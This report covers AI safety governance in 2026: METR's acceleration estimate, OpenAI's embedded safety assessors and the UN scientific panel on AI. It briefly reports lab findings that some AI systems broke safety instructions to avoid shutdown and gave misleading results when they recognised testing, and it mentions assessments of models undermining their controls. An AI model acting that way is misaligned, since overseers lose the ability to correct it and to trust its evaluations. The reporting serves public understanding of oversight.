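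METR soon alarmed many people by publishing an estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR wrote that the public version omitted some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers know that something is missing, but they have to take METR's word on the most important part of the argument. METR's staff had worked on the investigation for a few months, so it probably began before the September pledges.

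OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work.

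Several researchers said this was not what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make employees hesitate to report anything awkward.

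OpenAI replied that no standards existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo also won some useful protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

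OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme may well meet those commitments but fall short of Altman's pledge, which the company's announcement did not mention. He also doubts that Goodfire's work counts as outside scrutiny, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence.

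Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid disputes. The British institute has a similar problem, though its budget comes from taxpayers and does not depend on any company's approval.

By early December, OpenAI's assessors had not had time to finish. Transluce's six-week assessment would end around Christmas at the earliest, and Apollo's four-month assessment would last into 2027. Meanwhile, officials had begun to use compulsion. On 9 October, a new American task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). California sued OpenAI the week the company announced its assessors, and the state's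 attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages, which the company has not offered to any of its assessors.

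## 2018–2026: from United Nations advisory panels to a scientific panel

Most governments have no AI safety institute and depend on companies, the press or richer countries for information about advanced models. The United Nations (UN) has tried since 2018 to give them their own source of advice. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a panel on digital cooperation that year, and it reported in 2019. An expert group then prepared the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Both groups were temporary, and neither was responsible for keeping governments informed as the technology changed.

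In 2023 Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the body spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international debate and concluded that governments needed a scientific basis for that debate. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office inside the UN.

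Of the seven proposals, the panel and the dialogue advanced furthest. Governments endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created them by consensus on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. They were the cheapest proposals, since they need only meetings and a small staff, while a fund needs continuing donations.

The panel and the dialogue also commit governments to very little. The United Nations' *FAQ* explains that the panel will not set rules or prescribe policy, and that the dialogue cannot regulate. The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. When a reporter asked about AI weapons in Gaza, Guterres said he hoped the panel would clarify how armies were using the technology, but the mandate seems to rule this out.

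Help for poorer countries has moved more slowly, although governments say they want it most. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the first dialogue. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres was still promising capacity proposals "soon".

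### Who would guide the panel

An early draft of the resolution seems to have included two committees, one of experts and one of advisers. The International Chamber of Commerce's comments on the draft (ICC, 2025) quote a passage in which the Assembly elects forty advisers and divides the seats equally among the UN's regional groups. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting such a council change a report's wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment, and then approve the whole text by the same margin if it could not reach consensus. Unlike on the climate panel, one or two members could not have held up the others.

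Governments chose neither version. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, which he describes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

Both positions had merit. Developing countries had distrusted early climate assessments in which their own people took no part, and they had reason to fear the same with AI, since most leading researchers work in richer countries. Those countries could therefore expect plenty of seats without nominating anyone, but they could also point to the climate panel, whose member governments had been arguing about a timetable since early 2024.

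Governments found it easier to agree on limiting technology companies' influence, and the drafts became stricter about it. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the draft of 24 June required them to disclose conflicts and to keep doing so if appointed. By 17 July, another draft let the panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once, which gave governments more chances to comment but no control.

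Governments also distrusted the UN's agencies. Oweke writes that the agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that some lobby governments or interpret the rules to suit themselves. Member states therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They preferred to draw on the many agencies that work on AI rather than give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

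They got only part of this. The resolution asked Guterres to arrange support from across the UN system but didn't name an office. He put his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in charge of coordinating the secretariat. Gill works through the office that governments had been unwilling to rely on, though the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO also supply staff.

The resolution also does not explain how the panel's members should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they accepted a vague text. They reached consensus in August 2025 partly by leaving these questions to the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, who have to write the rules themselves.

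### Forty names for forty seats

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries, for forty places. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* lists the reviewers as the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, which also staff the secretariat. Guterres then sent the Assembly a list of exactly forty people. Governments could accept or reject the list but had no alternative candidates, so most of the selecting had happened inside the UN.

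The list is balanced on the measures that are easiest to count, with 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions and no more than two people of any nationality. China, Germany and the United States have two each. At their first meeting, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Mark Coeckelbergh, who complained in 2020 that the European Commission ignored its own expert group, is also a member.

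In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. More than a third of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote. According to Digital Watch, Ukraine supported the project but was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

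The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle a strategic technology. The panel has no power to do either, so her objection makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN become the place where governments discuss rules for AI, which is the purpose of the dialogue. The United States had let the resolution through six months earlier but had since announced its withdrawal from 66 other international bodies and agreements, so its attitude to such bodies had probably hardened more than its view of this one. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel despite her objection.

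### "Within existing resources"

The resolution gave the panel no new money. At the press conference where Guterres announced his forty candidates, a South African journalist, Sherwin Bryce-Pease, read him the clause asking for support "within existing resources" and pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first dialogue. According to the UN transcript, Guterres replied that he was sure funding could be found for a purpose of global interest, and that member states must pay their dues.

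He did find some. The panel's first report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The climate advisory group of 1986 had also started without a budget and turned to an American foundation, whose grant changed who did the work. Donations to this panel do not seem to have had that effect, but outsiders cannot easily check.

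Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the report does not state the amounts or conditions of the donations, or separate cash from help in kind. They do not claim that the donors influenced anything. They suggest paying for the panel from a common pool, so that nobody can link a government's gift to a particular piece of work. They also find it awkward that the panel warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms while depending on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

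Their article discloses that Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, and that the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### Members who work for technology companies

Four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to Oweke. The EU's scientific panel would exclude them if their employers provide AI models or systems. The UN requires its members to disclose their interests but does not exclude them for having any. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has formally promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else.

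Companies carry out much of the research on advanced AI, so a panel without anyone from industry might misunderstand it. But an employee who promises not to take instructions still has reasons to be cautious. Oweke notes that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable research. A member who works for one could find it hard to insist on including a study that damages her employer, even if nobody has told her to leave it out.

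Publishing members' declarations of interests would let readers judge this for themselves. Tucker and colleagues point out that none had been published when the panel released its first report in July 2026. They compare the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, so it is no more open about individuals than the AI panel was in July, but it has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules for when a member must step aside.

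### A report in four months

The panel first met online on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration, an arrangement meant to protect the scientists' independence. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two each from the ITU and the UN human rights office. This is more UN involvement than the governments in Oweke's account had wanted, although the UN says that it neither directs the panel's work nor approves its findings.

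Because the panel worked quickly, it left much of the wider consultation with outside experts for later, and it presents the report as a foundation for that consultation. Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report, had gone to outside specialists, companies and civil society groups before publication. The UN panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

The panel's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do, especially with AI agents. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over a year, task length would grow eightfold at the faster rate and just over threefold at the slower one. The panel expects agents soon to complete work that takes programmers days or weeks, but how soon depends on the rate, which matters to a government planning for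 2028.

The panel also finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can recognise when they are being tested and produce misleading results. The attack on Hugging Face became known later that month.

Much of the report is about unequal access to AI. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel argues that access alone will not help these countries much, because people also need skills, data in their own languages and institutions that can put the technology to use. Developing countries had been making a similar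 argument, and can now cite a scientific source for it.

### Borrowed words

The report's executive summary uses the term "evidence dilemma" for what the UN's press release calls an "evidence challenge". Bengio's other report also uses "evidence dilemma", so the term almost certainly came from him or from people who had worked on that earlier text. Both the summary and the press release mention only the danger of acting too late.

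The report's definition of AI follows a series of definitions that began with the OECD's expert group. The OECD had already dropped the idea that humans define a system's objectives, and the UN panel leaves out objectives altogether. Its definition describes machine systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs, and adds "actions" to the OECD's list of outputs, presumably to cover AI agents.

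Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that each revision of the definition has made the people who build AI less visible. He finds this inconsistent with the report's statement that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. He is right about the trend, though the OECD had a technical reason for its change, and a definition does not need to assign blame if the rest of the text does. But legislators in Washington and Brussels have copied such definitions before, and they may copy this one without the page about design decisions.

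### Disagreement without names

The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and the disclaimer says that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement. The drafters must have meant "unanimous", and the error suggests they were working quickly. Tucker and colleagues object that forty experts from different disciplines must have disagreed about something important, and that readers cannot see what. Ireland's objection to Bengio's first report was printed under the country's name, but no member of the UN panel has a similar objection on record.

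They also object to some of the evidence. The panel warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but it relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them. It may have had no choice, because few others have the access or computing power to run such tests. It could still have marked which findings came from companies.

Critics also complain that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophe over harms that existing systems cause. A similar argument arose in 2019, when Dignum threatened to leave the EU's expert group if its guidelines kept a passage on long-term risks. The criticism applies less to the UN report than it would to Bengio's other report. The UN report's executive summary discusses child sexual abuse material, deepfakes that target women, deaths linked to flattering chatbots, and the loss of languages, and whole chapters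 cover human rights and children. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that the panel never explains how it ranked its topics.

### The AI panel and the climate panel

The two panels give governments very different roles.

| | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Scientists who lead the working groups, mostly from nominations |
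| Who pays | The UN, three governments and a private fund | Mainly governments |
| Who makes the rules | Co-chairs and vice-chairs | A plenary of governments |
| Who approves the text | The members | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Time for a full assessment | One year | Six to seven years, according to Oweke |
| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody |

Neither panel can make a government reply to its advice. Line-by-line approval by governments partly makes up for this on the climate panel, but the AI panel has no equivalent. Its members can therefore write what they believe, but ministers can ignore it without contradicting anything they have approved.

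Oweke thinks such a panel can fail if governments are so involved that it loses its scientific credibility, or if it is so isolated that its findings are irrelevant to policymakers. He thinks the AI panel can avoid both problems if it chooses evidence by clear methods, explains its procedures and represents different views. This is sensible, but the panel's forty members meet mostly online, and most know little about the UN. They would have to build habits that the climate panel developed over decades with governments present.

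Governments could also accept a mild duty to respond without interfering with the science. The Assembly might ask each country to state in writing which findings it accepts and what it plans to do. The US Congress imposed a stronger version of this duty on the Department of Defense after the American commission on AI reported in 2021.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened on 6 July 2026, five days after the report came out. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Many delegations had probably drafted their statements before their experts could read the report.

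The panel presented its findings, and over 30 members were due to attend. The delegations' statements showed little common ground. EJIL: Talk! found that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and that those of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be "grounded in international human rights law". Many speakers called for coordination between national rules but said very little about where governments should deal with AI as a danger to peace and security.

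The only common theme that could lead to commitments was access to the technology and the ability to govern it. The panel's findings support that theme, but it did not depend on them, because governments had already put capacity first in their submissions. The panel's warnings about agents and loss of control received less attention.

China was well prepared for this agenda, having urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" when the Assembly appointed it in February. In Geneva, Song Haitao, a Chinese member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented the panel's work on governance and reliability. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he explained that developing countries lack the means to evaluate and audit AI, then praised China for building that capacity through the UN. The point about developing countries is in the panel's report, but the praise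 is Chinese foreign policy, and members are not supposed to speak for any government. Xinhua is a state agency with its own reasons to pick out that remark, so he may have made it only in passing.

The meeting ended with general appeals. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance, which does not commit anyone to a particular measure. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) notes that more than 500 of the written submissions had asked for the process to continue. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, when the panel is due to present its next annual report.

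That same week in Geneva, the UN system launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which competes with the scientific panel for attention. The commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that it has no members from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert who sits on the scientific panel, signed an open letter of protest. The commission's task is practical, mainly widening access and building trust, which is the subject governments in Geneva agreed on.

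### Stronger advice, less review

Between annual reports the panel can publish thematic briefs, which Oweke says receive less scientific scrutiny. The first brief, on AI agents, argued that governments should introduce safeguards now and not wait for researchers to explain exactly how accidents might happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) connects the panel's call for stronger protection with the attack on Hugging Face.

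If TecnoAndroid describes the brief correctly, it comes close to a recommendation, which the panel's mandate discourages. The panel has so far put its firmest advice in this kind of document, which fewer people check. The Bellagio group made an argument similar to the brief's about the climate in 1987. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how burdensome the safeguards are if the danger turns out to be small.

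### Company chiefs at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue) briefed the UN Security Council. Bengio also spoke. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can pass binding resolutions, although the United States and China can each veto them. The executives addressed foreign ministers and ambassadors from fifteen countries, whereas the panel had presented its work to thousands of people in Geneva that July.

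The executives wanted different things. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and for common standards for testing models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also wanted an international system for reporting serious incidents. Altman said that decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, also called for more disclosure of incidents. But according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he named unequal access to powerful AI as the biggest risk and warned against stories that rely on fear. His company hosts open models, so that view also suits its business.

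Bengio used part of his time to tell the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race results from their own choices (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). This was useful because the Council would otherwise have heard about the companies' situation only from the companies. But it is a judgement about business and politics rather than a finding of his panel, and the ambassadors knew him as the panel's co-chair.

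The other co-chair, Ressa, was absent. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticizes the Council for hearing from no women and nobody from civil society or the developing world, apart from the countries' own representatives, and says that inviting her would have helped. It also faults the Council for not considering a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

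The United States would probably have said no. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

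Calls for such an agency continued outside the Council. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) relays the story from Reuters). Bengio was among them, and the open letter allowed him to make proposals that his panel's report could not. Guterres cannot compel governments to act, but he also told a summit in Barbados that they should create a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

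### Washington and Beijing talk directly

Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House the day after the Council met. Their officials had already discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Axios reported on 25 September that the two countries had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, and the US government announced a channel for incidents alongside it. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

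The American and Chinese governments have good reasons to talk without the other 191 UN member states. By the panel's figures, their countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, a direct message between the two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding within hours, which a yearly report could not do.

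Other countries are not part of these talks and may learn of an incident only if the United States or China decides to tell them. The panel could be of some use, because American and Chinese officials will need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and two scientists from each country already serve on the panel. However, the United States voted against appointing them.
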